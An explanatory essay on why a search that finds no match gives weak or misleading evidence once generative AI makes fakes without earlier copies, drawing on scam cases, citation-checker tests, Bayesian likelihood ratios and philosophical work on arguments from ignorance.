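# When a check that finds nothing gives false reassurance about AI-generated outputs

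## What do search, plagiarism and citation checks do, and what does "nothing found" mean?

A *match check* searches a stored collection for a match to a given item. Examples include reverse image search, plagiarism software and looking up a cited paper in a scholarly database. People have used such checks for years to catch stolen photographs, copied essays and bad references. The checks often find nothing, and what that means depends on what the collection holds and how people make fakes. Generative AI, software that produces pictures or text on request, has changed the second of these.

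In early 2023, someone posing as the mother of the actor Brad Pitt wrote to Anne, a French interior designer in her fifties, and later introduced her to "Brad", who claimed to have kidney cancer and sent photographs of himself in a hospital bed. Anne searched for the pictures online and found no copies. Cluley (2025), in *No, Brad Pitt isn't in love with you*, quotes her as concluding that he "had taken those selfies just for me". She eventually wired him about 830,000 euros. Nolan (2025), in *Brad Pitt slams ‘awful’ AI scammers who faked relationship*, relays reports that the scammers had used AI image software to create their version of the actor. If so, Anne's search may have worked properly and found nothing because no earlier copies existed.

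### How the three checks work

Reverse image search takes a picture as the query. The search engine TinEye reduces the picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with every image in an index that the company builds by crawling the web. It does not use file names or metadata. Cropped, resized and edited copies still match, but a different photograph of the same person usually does not. The index holds billions of images, but TinEye says it leaves out social media sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. According to Indicator's guide for investigators, the usual searches through Google, Bing and Yandex reach only public websites that a search engine can index. TinEye explains that finding no results means the image is not in its index, and that the image may still exist elsewhere online.

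Turnitin, text-similarity software that many universities use, compares a student's paper with web pages, journals and papers that other students have handed in. It returns a similarity score, the percentage of the paper that matches text in the database. The company says that the product does not check for plagiarism. An essay full of properly cited quotations can score high, so the instructor has to judge what the matches mean. Tamayo, answering students' questions for the library of De La Salle University, warns that a low score does not always mean an honest paper. The collection searched can also vary between assignments, because the comparison covers only the search targets selected for each one, according to Turnitin's *The Similarity Report Explained*.

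Citation lookup works on bibliographic records. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free tool that shows the steps clearly. It strips stray formatting from the reference and asks Crossref, a register of more than 140 million scholarly works, for the three closest candidates. It then scores how alike the reference and the candidate are, using the formula

similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

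where lev(a, b) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn text a into text b, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts. Three wrong letters in a title of 60 characters give a similarity of 0.95. If the best overall score falls below 70 out of 100, or some detail disagrees, the tool also queries two other databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and compares the lists of authors. It reports the reference as existing if the final match score exceeds 50.

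All three checks can find only what is in their collections. A collection's *coverage* is the share of relevant items it contains, and coverage is never complete. Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, which is why the tool consults several databases. Matching can also miss a work that is in the collection. When Crossref tested its matching methods on 2,000 reference strings, the older method recovered 86.85% of the correct links and the best newer one recovered 94.56%.

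### Copy checks and existence checks

These tools differ in what a match is supposed to show. In a *copy check*, a match counts against the item, such as when a profile photo belongs to somebody else or an essay repeats a published article. In an *existence check*, a match counts in the item's favor because the cited paper or court case exists.

People have long taken reassurance from a search for copies that finds nothing. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, suggested that daters run an image search on a love interest's photo, and said that the same picture under several names probably means a scammer. That rule covers only matches, but it was natural to infer the reverse, that a photo with no matches is probably genuine. Garbo's guide to reverse image search tells readers that finding no results "isn't necessarily a bad thing", since the photo might be on a private Instagram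 account. AARP's *How to Tell if an Online Photo Is Fake* goes further and recommends the search for "confirming the reality of photos". Its opening example is a doctored picture of the footballer Lionel Messi holding an Israeli flag. In that case there was an original to find, because the forger had altered a real photograph of Messi holding a company's sign.

It was reasonable to take comfort when a search found no match, because a scammer who needed a face generally had to take an existing picture. Many still do, and *What to know about the innocent people romance scammers use as bait* (Gelineau, 2026) describes the people whose pictures are stolen for these fake personas. A search that can catch such theft gives some information when it finds nothing, but much less if the picture never had an earlier copy.

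When a check for whether a cited source exists finds nothing, the result should always have been treated as a warning. But readers could reasonably ignore it, because databases had gaps and the missing source might just be obscure. Inera's *Crossref Reference Checking & Correction* explains that its editing program reports how many references matched, not how many failed, because Crossref's database was significantly smaller than the medical index PubMed and might leave large numbers unmatched. This design was reasonable when most misses came from gaps in the database, but it also made the misses easy to overlook.

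Later advice is stricter. MBZUAI's *ChatGPT gave me some citations, but I can’t find them, what now?* advises students to try several databases and, if the source still does not appear, to assume that it may not exist and leave it out. Researchers use a similar rule to count *fabricated references*, which are citations to works that do not exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) classified a citation as fabricated if they could find no corresponding paper, or if the nearest paper differed in at least two key details, such as title and authors. Some real sources are still hard to find, though. The manuscript-checking program described in *RefVerifier* (2026) labels a cited unpublished manuscript "unvalidatable" and reserves "suspicious" for references whose details contradict the record.

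The two kinds of check mislead people differently. Anne took it as good news when a plagiarism check found nothing. A reader who cannot find a cited paper may dismiss that warning by assuming the journal is obscure.

A check can make either kind of error only if it has run. An *empty result* means that the check ran properly and found no match. A *failed run* means that the check did not work, because of an error or blocked access, and it is no evidence either way. The two can look alike on a screen, but good tools distinguish them. According to National Chengchi University's *Turnitin Instructor Guide*, a greyed-out icon in Turnitin means that the software is still generating the report or that the assignment's settings are delaying it, which is different from a score of zero. One of the lookup tools in *HALLMARK* (2026), a test suite for programs that verify citations, returns errors in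 a field separate from the verdict and stops after 180 seconds. The published algorithm for CheckIfExist has no such field in its output, so a failure to reach a database could be mistaken for a paper's absence from it unless the surrounding code catches the error.

RPI's *I can’t find the citations that ChatGPT gave me* warns that some websites block the search engines attached to chatbots, so a chatbot's search can also miss pages on those sites. The records that a check relies on can also contain unnoticed errors. Crossref staff discovered that their public metadata showed fewer matched references than their existing software found when they ran it again. Anyone relying on the metadata would have seen some references listed as unmatched that a working check would have matched.

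### New, original, genuine and true

Even when a check has run on a large collection, finding nothing shows at most that the item is *new*, meaning that no earlier copy of it exists. People tend to want more than that. An item is *original* if its maker thought it up instead of taking it from someone else. It is *genuine* if it was made by whom, or in the way, its presenter claims. It is *true* if what it states or shows is the case. An item can have any one of these four properties without the others, as four invented items illustrate.

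| Item | New | Original | Genuine | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's rewording of a classmate's mistaken essay, which a student hands in as her own work | Yes | No | No | No |
| A worthless cold cure that a quack thinks up unaided, unaware that others sold it before him, and publishes under a famous doctor's name | No | Yes | No | No |
| A publisher's labelled reprint of an old horoscope that came out wrong | No | No | Yes | No |
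| A correct encyclopedia paragraph that a student copies and signs | No | No | No | Yes |

A copy check gives direct evidence only about the first column. Anne went straight from "new" to "genuine", and official advice can encourage people to do the same. CCPC's *What are the warning signs of a romance scam?*, from Ireland's consumer protection authority, presents reverse image search under a heading about checking whether a photo is genuine. But it also warns about AI pictures and says that a convincing photo does not prove that the person is genuine.

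Whether something is genuine also depends on the claim that comes with it. CBS News' *In the cutthroat world of online dating, men use AI* quotes a dating-app user who called the effect of AI on his photos "very subtle". Such a picture may be new and may really show the account's owner, but it is not genuine if he presents it as unretouched.

A citation lookup can confirm that a paper exists without confirming that its findings are right or that it supports the sentence citing it. Matching statements on the web are even weaker evidence, because anyone can plant them. Prada (2026), in *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI*, reports that US federal prosecutors allege a romance scammer flooded the web with false claims, which Google's AI then repeated as fact.

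### Measuring what a result is worth

Medicine has standard terms for this, and they apply to photographs and citations with little change. For example, a hypothetical test might screen 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Test negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of people who are ill before any test, here 10%. The *detection rate* is the share of ill people whom the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of healthy people whom it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are ill, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Although the test flags only one healthy person in ten, more than half of its alarms are false because healthy people outnumber ill people nine to one.

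Someone who has just tested negative cares instead about the share of negatives that are truly negative. Here it is 810 of 830, about 97.6%, but it is that high partly because 90% of the group were healthy to begin with. If the same test is given to a group in which 500 of 1,000 are ill, it misses 100 of the ill people and correctly clears 450 healthy ones, so the share drops to 450 of 550, or 82%.

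Bayes' rule separates what the test contributes from what was known beforehand. In its odds form it reads

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a result is if the person is ill than if the person is healthy. For a positive result in the table, it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. The odds of illness before the test are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, so a positive result raises them to 8 to 9, which is the same 47%. For a negative result, the ratio is the 20% of ill people whom the test misses divided by the 90% of healthy people whom it clears, or 2/9. This lowers the odds to 2 to 81, a probability of about 2.4%. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly correct only when the ratio is exactly 1.

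When these medical terms are applied here, "fake" corresponds to "ill" and "genuine" to "healthy". An empty result is a negative (the all-clear) in a copy check but a positive (the alarm) in an existence check.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, supply real counts. They ran five citation checkers on 104 references from three documents, having established by hand that 33 were problematic and 71 were sound. Their counts give these rates:

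| Tool | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Share of passed references that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% | 95% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% | 77% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% | 91% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% | 67% |
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% | 97% |

The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. "Problematic" also covered real works with wrong details as well as invented ones. Still, the table shows why a detection rate means little without the share of good references that were also flagged. HalRef flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the good ones. Its likelihood ratio for a flag is just under 1, so in this test a flag from HalRef gave practically no information about whether a reference was bad.

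RefChecker did far better at catching bad references, missing only one of 33, but its flags have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. Nearly a third of the references here were bad, so about half of its flags were correct. In a bibliography with one bad reference in a hundred, about 98 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

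## When is finding nothing evidence that there is nothing?

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the earliest known use of the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence to a dispute about boulders. In 1894 Henry Howorth disputed the view that glaciers had carried certain foreign rocks to England. He thought Danish pirates had used them as anchors, and argued that a huge ice sheet would have left a moraine, the bank of debris that builds up at the front of a glacier. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that a possible moraine had already been found, and that the lack of one would not rule out the ice. He quoted the saying in support and credited it to his colleague Dugald Bell. Yet in 1897 Bell himself relied on missing evidence when he argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it would have left traces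 "in innumerable localities all over the country" and hardly any had been found.

Bell could consistently hold both positions because a glacier may leave no moraine that anyone will ever find, while a sea that covers a wide area leaves traces in many places. The value of an empty search depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Philosophers agree on this, but they disagree about whether a search that was unlikely to succeed provides any evidence at all.

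*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives examples of people using and rejecting the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, used it when UN inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. The philosopher Jonathan Adler called it "false in both detail and in spirit" and pointed to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a watchdog's silence shows that the intruder was no stranger. Logicians call an inference from a lack of evidence an *argument from ignorance*. Douglas Walton, who wrote a book on such arguments, noted that some of them are valid. One valid form is "If p were true, I would have evidence of it; I have none; therefore p is false." But the first premise allows no exceptions, so it is false for a watchdog that sometimes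 sleeps through burglaries.

### The proof, and the size of the effect

Probability theory can deal with the exceptions. Suppose that a man wonders whether a fox visits his garden at night. Let H be the claim that it does, and E the event that he sees it when he looks out of the kitchen window. P(H) is the probability he gives to H before looking, P(H | E) the probability after a sighting, and P(H | ¬E) the probability after he has looked and seen nothing. His probability before looking must equal the average of the two he might end up with, weighted by the chance of each outcome:

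P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | ¬E) × P(¬E)

A weighted average lies between the numbers that go into it. So if seeing the fox would raise his probability, seeing nothing must lower it, as long as both outcomes are possible. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, gives a version of this proof and adds that absence of proof is not proof of absence.

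Rearranging the equation shows how large the drop is:

P(H) − P(H | ¬E) = [P(E) / P(¬E)] × [P(H | E) − P(H)]

Seeing no fox lowers his confidence that one visits by the rise a sighting would have caused, multiplied by the odds of a sighting. If he starts at 50%, and one glance has a 1% chance of catching a fox that does visit, a clear sighting raises his confidence to 100%, and an empty lawn lowers it to about 49.75%. If a motion-triggered camera with a 95% chance of catching the fox recorded nothing, his confidence would fall from 50% to below 5%.

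Many weak searches can add up to strong evidence. If each glance has an independent 1% chance of spotting a fox that visits the garden, 300 empty glances also bring his probability that there is a fox below 5%. But the glances may all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that any fox in this garden comes only after he has gone to bed. Then no number of empty evening glances can bring his probability below one third, because they would all miss a fox that comes late.

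The proof also rules out arguments in which both outcomes support the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's essay gives an example from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942, Earl Warren was testifying in favor of action against Japanese Americans when a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" because it suggested to him that they were waiting for a coordinated strike. But if sabotage would have been evidence of an organized group of saboteurs, its absence had to be evidence against one, however slight.

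This is easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Warren had started with a 10% probability for a patient group that would not have acted yet, 10% for an impatient group that had an 80% chance of striking by then, and 80% for no group. A winter without an attack raises the probability of the patient group from 10% to about 11%, but lowers the probability that any group exists from 20% to 13%. Someone who thinks only about the patient group will feel that events are proving him right.

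Stephens gives three conditions for treating a failed search as evidence against a hypothesis H. The searcher must not already be certain of H. What she looks for must be more probable if H is true than if it is false, which he calls the condition of genuine evidence. And she must take account of everything else she knows. In his example, someone in a snowbound cabin sees no bear tracks outside, which is normally evidence that no bear has come by. But if a friend at the cabin always covers up the tracks, the snow will look the same either way, so the lack of visible tracks is not evidence. Seeing no tracks is also not evidence if she never looks, since her chance of seeing any is about zero whether or not a bear came by. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore correct when nobody has searched. For example, if no one has studied a drug's side effects, the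 lack of findings is no reason to conclude that it has no harmful ones.

The argument depends almost entirely on the condition that tracks would be genuine evidence of a bear. If tracks are more probable with a bear than without one, then bare snow must be less probable with a bear than without one, because the probabilities of tracks and bare snow add up to one in each case. A defender of the saying therefore has to deny that the search could have told the two cases apart, or say that the effect is too small to matter. Stephens warns that his argument gives only the direction of the change, and that other evidence may outweigh it.

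### Sober's fossils and Strevens's reply

In 2009, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober asked whether an observation is evidence about a hypothesis at all, and how much evidence it provides. Under the *Law of Likelihood*, which he used to answer both questions, an observation favors whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly.

Sober considers two living species that either share an ancestor or arose separately. A fossil intermediate in form between them would favor common ancestry, because such a creature is more likely to have existed if the species share an ancestor. Failing to find one must then favor separate ancestry, by the same subtraction as in the bear example. How strongly it does so depends on the chance that such a creature, if it existed, left a fossil that somebody found.

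Suppose, for illustration, that an intermediate form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, and had a 20% chance of existing if they do not. Suppose too that, if it existed, its chance of turning up as a fossil is the same in both cases.

| Chance of finding a fossil if the form existed | A find favors common ancestry by | An empty search favors separate ancestry by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 to 1 | 1.008 to 1 |
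| 50% | 5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 90% | 5 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 |

The chance of discovery multiplies both probabilities in the middle column, so it cancels out there, but it does not cancel out of the last column. Fossils are rare, so the top row is the realistic one, and in that row an empty search barely changes the odds. Sober concluded that the saying is strictly false but often close to the truth. He wrote that when something makes a small difference, "it often seems harmless to say that it ...".

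He also pointed out that a dig usually turns up other fossils even when it fails to turn up an intermediate, and these may favor either hypothesis. Someone who reports only that the intermediate was missing leaves out that evidence.

In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober, Strevens (2008) objected that Sober makes the saying mean the opposite of what it seems to mean. Strevens thought that the statisticians who wear it on T-shirts might be sincere. He proposed that the saying is about *objective* evidence, whose strength different investigators can agree on. An empty search does give some reason to believe that there was nothing to find, but the strength of that reason depends on each person's assumptions, so a science that relies on consensus may officially disregard it.

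His argument starts from the narrower claim, h, that the intermediate form existed. If it never did, the probability of finding no fossil is about 1, and nobody disputes that. If it did exist, the probability of an empty dig depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, how its remains might have been preserved and whether the expedition dug in the right place. In symbols, with ¬e for the empty dig,

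P(¬e | h) = P(¬e | h & a₁) × P(a₁) + P(¬e | h & a₂) × P(a₂) + …

where each a is one complete account of those circumstances. Experts will give the accounts different probabilities. If one of them arrives at a 30% chance of an empty dig and another at 99%, the first should treat the result as evidence of better than three to one against the animal, and the second should hardly notice it.

Strevens argued that finding a fossil is less subjective evidence than finding none. The same guesses go into the probability of a find, but the strength of the evidence does not depend on their exact values. If the animal never existed, there can be no fossil, so a find is decisive evidence that it did, as long as the probability of finding one was above zero. When the question is common ancestry, the disputed factors cancel, as they do in the middle column of the table. When a search finds nothing, the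 strength of the evidence does depend on the exact values of the guesses.

This view implies that no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence that something does not exist, unless the searchers have looked everywhere it could be. Strevens called that "a rather extreme doctrine" and said he was interpreting the T-shirt, not defending it.

Strevens's point seems too extreme, because investigators can often measure the chance of a miss. A publisher who wants to know how far to trust a proofreader's clean report can plant twenty misprints in a manuscript and count how many she catches. If she catches nineteen, her chance of overlooking a misprint is somewhere near 5%, and anyone can check the count. People may still argue about whether the planted misprints were as hard to spot as real ones, but that is a much smaller argument. Experts also don't need to agree on an exact figure.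 If they all put the chance of a miss somewhere between 10% and 50%, they all agree that an empty search favors absence by at least two to one. Strevens's point holds best where nobody can run such a test, as with extinct animals.

Stephens mentions that medical statisticians have their own reason to like the saying. A trial that finds no significant difference between a drug and a placebo may have been too small to detect one. A trial's *power* is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size, and the significance level alone doesn't determine it. If a trial has a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 20%, a negative result favors "no effect" by 95 to 80, which is very weak evidence. If its power is 90%, the same result favors "no effect" by 95 to 10. Papers on two such trials might both report "no significant difference".

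### Where evidence rarely survives

Archaeologists can have a high chance of finding traces of a settlement if there was one. Brewer cites Efraim Wallach's argument that human settlements leave a lot of material, which is easy to distinguish from its surroundings, and that much of it does not rot. Finding nothing when excavating a supposed town site is therefore strong evidence that no town was there. The fossil record is far less complete. Paleontologists thought the coelacanth, a fish absent from the record since the Cretaceous, had been extinct for tens of millions of years, until a live one was found off South Africa in 1938.

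Brewer thinks that accounts such as Sober's and Wallach's leave out something scientists do. Brewer's example is the beginning of plate tectonics, the slow movement of the slabs that make up the Earth's surface. Proposed dates range from about 4 billion to less than 1 billion years ago. Many geologists think certain rocks form only where plates move. One is blueschist, which needs the temperatures and pressures found where one plate slides beneath another. Apart from a few disputed cases, the record contains these rocks only from about the last billion years. The geologist Robert Stern inferred from their absence from the earlier record that plates were not moving in the period just before. But traces that old seldom survive, so on the probabilistic account their absence should count for very little.

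On what Brewer calls the Pragmatic View, geologists should treat the absence of blueschist as evidence anyway, because doing so gives them something to investigate. Those who believe in an earlier start to plate tectonics have to explain why it is missing. Erosion may have removed it, a hotter Earth may have recycled its crust faster, or the early plates may never have made any. Geologists can test the consequences of each explanation.

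This is good advice about research, but it doesn't refute the probabilistic account. Stern argued that erosion would have destroyed different kinds of rock at different rates, so if it had emptied the record, their frequencies should not rise and fall together as they do. He also argued that since evidence survives from before and after the gap, it should have survived from the years between. Brewer notes that some unusual catastrophe could undermine either argument. Still, both are attempts to show that the rocks would be there if plates had been moving, which is what the probabilistic account requires.

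Brewer adds a reason to act on a hypothesis for a while, which is different from a reason to believe it. Someone who has felt through her coat for her keys may go and search the car without being sure that the keys aren't in the coat. Other arguments from ignorance are practical in this way too. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* maintains that some are cogent even if a true claim would not necessarily be known to be true. Under the presumption of innocence, for example, a court acquits when it lacks proof of guilt, though many guilty people leave no proof behind.

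### "If that were true I would have heard about it by now"

Most people do not dig for fossils. They conclude that something has not happened because nobody has told them that it has. A woman who lives near a town's only bridge takes it to be standing this afternoon, although she has not seen it since yesterday. Goldberg (2011), in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, made this kind of reasoning a subject for philosophers. Her argument has four premises:

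1. If the bridge had fallen, someone would have found out.
2. Whoever found out would have reported it.
3. The report would have reached her by now.
4. She has heard nothing.

Suppose someone concludes that a bridge has not fallen because she has seen no news of a collapse. That news would have to pass through three steps to reach her, including the local paper printing the story and her reading it. If each step has a 90% chance of working, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that the news would reach her is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If the paper prints only one in twenty stories of this kind, the chance is at most 5%, however carefully she reads it.

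The first premise is reasonable for a bridge with traffic on it, but much less so for a hairline crack in one of the piers, which might go unnoticed until an engineer inspects it. Official statements often leave unclear whether the premise holds. Cummings (2015) examines statements by public health bodies that there is "no evidence" of some danger, in episodes such as the British epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease. She shows that they serve as premises in arguments from ignorance, generally used to discount a risk. Such a statement is weak evidence of safety unless somebody has looked for the danger, and for long enough. The human disease linked to BSE takes years to appear, so a lack of patients in the early years could not show that beef was safe.

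The second premise fails when the people who know have a reason to keep quiet, or when the news is too dull to pass on. A company may not announce that its product failed a test. Nobody announces that a neighbor's cat has had kittens, so hearing nothing about kittens is no evidence that there are none.

The third premise is about the listener and her sources. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list Goldberg's conditions, which include enough time for the news to travel and a listener who is in a position to receive it. Someone just back from a week in the mountains without a phone does not meet them. They also discuss Axel Gelfert's requirement that news spread beyond the source that first picks it up. A local reporter may supply a global agency, which supplies a national one, which supplies the listener's newspaper, and a story can stop at any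 of these points. If ten newspapers all rely on one agency for foreign news, the silence of all ten is little more evidence that nothing happened than the silence of the agency alone.

Pedersen and Kallestrup call the ideal case *epistemic coverage*. In this case, for a high proportion of claims p on some subject, a person has evidence for p through her source if and only if p is true. Suppose this holds for claims about whether the bridge fell. If she has no evidence that it fell, then it did not fall, and so she must also have evidence that it did not. Newspapers don't print the news that a bridge is still standing, so her evidence has to be their silence. Here, a lack of good evidence for p is good evidence against it. This condition is hard to meet because the source must miss almost nothing and invent almost nothing. As an example of a false report, Pedersen and Kallestrup mention an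 obituary of the elder George Bush that *Der Spiegel* put online in December 2012, when he was still alive.

Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, holds that reasoning from ignorance can yield knowledge if the reasoner knows independently that she would have learned the truth. To find out whether her sources are good enough for this, she can take someone else's list of past events, such as the council's record of road closures, and see how many she heard about promptly. This is a better test than using only the events she knows about, which would make her sources look too reliable because she cannot count the events she still has not heard about.

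The problem becomes serious in an *epistemic bubble*, a circle of sources that leaves out relevant information, sometimes without anyone intending it. To someone inside one, silence feels the same as it would in a well-informed circle. Being in a bubble can also make a person reject the news when it does come. If an outsider tells her that the bridge is down, she may answer that she would have heard, even though he has just told her. Her confidence in her usual sources is a reason to ask him for details, and may even be a reason to doubt him, but it doesn't justify ignoring his report.

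Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats this dismissal of surprising claims as a move in a conversation. She considers Goldberg's coverage a special case of Walton's view that people use argument to settle, for the time being, what they will take as known. Relying on coverage keeps that argument to a minimum, since a person can dismiss a claim without hearing the case for it. Walton regarded the result as a presumption that new information can overturn, and recognized that treating it as a finished proof is a fallacy.

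Hundleby also repeats an example, which Walton took from a writer named Brewka, that shows why "usually" is dangerous in these arguments. Men usually do not have beards, but it does not follow that someone with a beard is usually not a man. Similarly, "if p were true, I would usually have heard" does not imply "I have not heard, so p is usually false". Suppose a friend calls nine times out of ten when she comes to town, and her letter made it 99% certain that she was coming today. If she has not called by evening, the odds that she is in town have fallen by a factor of ten, but the probability is still about 91%.

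Some of Goldberg's critics accept that people can know things in this way but argue about why it counts as knowledge. Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, argues that Goldberg's account fails to show what is social about this knowledge. He proposes that the woman near the bridge shares the credit for being right with the community that would have told her. His answer does not change the practical tests of the three premises.

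### Closed and open worlds

Database designers have to decide in advance how to treat a missing statement. Under the *closed-world assumption*, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out in 1978, any basic statement that the database neither contains nor implies counts as false. For example, if an airline's timetable shows no direct flight from Oslo to Lima, there isn't one. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing statement counts as unknown. A hospital should read a patient's allergy list this way, because a blank list may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. Careful record-keepers therefore record "no known allergies" explicitly.

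For a database D, the closed-world rule produces a larger set of statements:

CWA(D) = D together with "not A", for every basic statement A that D does not imply

Applying the rule means treating the database as complete, which has two odd consequences. First, adding a premise can invalidate a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. When the airline adds a flight to Lima, the conclusion that there is no such flight no longer follows. Second, the rule can contradict the data. For example, if a host writes down only "Ann or Ben is bringing the cake", the note does not imply that Ann is bringing it, so the rule adds that she is not. The rule adds the same about Ben for the same reason. Together, these additions imply that nobody is bringing the cake, which contradicts the note.

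Ordinary business databases mostly treat a missing fact as false. The standard languages for publishing linked facts on the web treat it as unknown, since another site may hold it. Many collections need both approaches. A library catalogue, for example, may list every book bought since 1990 but only part of the older stock. If a recent novel is missing from the catalogue, the library does not own it, but a missing Victorian pamphlet may still be on the shelves, so someone should check. Neither absence shows that the book was never published, because the catalogue lists only what one library owns.

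## When does an empty result stop reassuring and start to warn?

The meaning of an empty result from a reverse image search depends on how often the search finds nothing for a fake and how often it finds nothing for a genuine picture. Both rates can change while the software stays the same, so an empty result can mean something different than it did ten years ago.

Let g be the share of fakes that come from a generator, and 1 − g the share copied from an earlier picture. Let s be the chance that the search finds the original of a copied fake, and m the chance that it finds a match for a genuine item, such as a portrait that its owner has also posted elsewhere. Suppose for now that generated fakes never have a match.

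A fake comes up empty either because a generator made it, or because someone copied it and the search missed the original. Adding the two chances gives

P(empty | fake) = g + (1 − g)(1 − s) = 1 − s(1 − g)

A genuine item comes up empty with probability 1 − m. The likelihood ratio of an empty result is therefore

[1 − s(1 − g)] / (1 − m)

An empty result reassures only while this ratio is below 1. This requires s(1 − g), the detection rate for fakes of all kinds, to be greater than m, the false-positive rate, so the search must find matches for fakes more often than for genuine items. An empty result stops reassuring when g reaches 1 − m/s, and above that value it becomes a warning.

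An empty result can be a warning only if some genuine items have matches, and a strong warning only if most of them do. If none did, m would be zero, and an empty result could at worst be uninformative.

### Two photographs

The numbers in this example are invented. A search finds 80% of copied fakes, and 100 of every 1,000 photographs that people check are fake.

Suppose first that the photographs are private portraits, and that only 5% of genuine ones have a match. The search finds nothing for 855 of the 900 genuine portraits. If all 100 fakes are copies, it misses 20 of them, so 20 of the 875 portraits with empty results are fake, or 2.3%. If 90 of the fakes are generated, it misses those 90 and two of the ten copies, so 92 of the 947 portraits with empty results are fake, or 9.7%. The chance of a fake was 10% before the search, so an empty result barely lowers it in this second case.

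Now suppose the photographs are presented as showing a major public event, such as a coronation. Newspapers and websites republish such pictures, so the search finds a match for 70% of the 900 genuine photographs and nothing for the other 270. The copied fakes are old pictures of other crowds. If all the fakes are copies, 20 of the 290 photographs with empty results are fake, or 6.9%. If 90 of the fakes are generated, 92 of the 362 photographs with empty results are fake, or 25.4%, so an empty result is now a warning.

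| Share of fakes that are generated | Chance of a fake after an empty result: private portrait | Chance of a fake after an empty result: public event |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 18.2% |
| 90% | 9.7% | 25.4% |
| 100% | 10.5% | 27.0% |

For the public event, an empty result becomes evidence of a fake once more than one fake in eight is generated (g = 0.125). For the private portrait, the turning point is about 0.94, and even above it the evidence is very weak. Anne's search for the hospital pictures was closer to the portrait case. Real selfies taken only for her would also have had no copies online, so she could learn very little from finding none if scammers who pose as celebrities mostly use generated pictures.

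The meaning of a match also changes, because its likelihood ratio is s(1 − g)/m. For the private portrait, this falls from 16 when all fakes are copies to 1.6 when 90% are generated. For the public event, it falls from 1.14 to 0.11 over the same range, so a match becomes evidence that the picture is genuine, and the copy check in effect becomes an existence check. In practice, someone who gets a match can open it and see whether the picture is older than the event, which she can't do with an empty result.

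Generated fakes sometimes have matches, because a fake that spreads online leaves copies. If the search finds a match for a share r of generated fakes, the condition for reassurance becomes s(1 − g) + rg > m. For a picture that a scammer sends to one victim, r is close to zero. For a widely shared fake, r may be high, but the matches may only be other people's posts of the same fake.

### References that nobody can find

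The same formula applies to existence checks. A fabricated reference has no match, so g is 1, while most real references do have one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of real references are missing from the databases. Then m is 0.95 and the likelihood ratio of an empty result is 1/0.05, or 20, which is a fairly strong warning that the reference is fabricated.

Even so, a reference that nobody can find is probably real when fabrication is rare. If one reference in 10,000 is fabricated, a batch of 10,000 contains one fabricated reference and about 500 real ones that the databases lack, so a reference that nobody can find has a 0.2% chance of being fabricated. If 2% are fabricated, the batch contains 200 fabricated references and 490 real ones that the databases lack, and the chance rises to 29%. The 2% is only an illustration, though researchers such as Sakai and colleagues now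 count fabricated references in real papers.

With these databases, a reference that can't be found is more likely fabricated than real if more than one in 21 references is fabricated. Better coverage would lower that threshold. If the databases were missing only 1% of real references, the likelihood ratio would be 100, and at a base rate of 2%, the chance that a missing reference was fabricated would be 67%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, that chance would be only about 1%.

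### Three causes of change

Generative AI can change what an empty result means by changing the mix of fakes, as when scammers who used to steal pictures start to generate them. It can also raise the base rate of fakes by making faking so easy that more people do it. The third quantity, how often a genuine item should have a match, depends mostly on the claim that comes with the item and how much time has passed.

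The mix of fakes and the base rate are easy to confuse because changing either can leave a person with a similar risk. If every fake of the private portrait is a copy and the base rate rises from 10% to 30%, the chance of a fake after an empty result is 8.3%, close to the 9.7% that came from changing the mix. But the search still works well when the base rate rises, since it cuts the risk from 30% to 8.3%, whereas after the change in mix it only cut the risk from 10% to 9.7%. A better search engine would help in the first case but hardly at all in the second, which needs a different kind of evidence.

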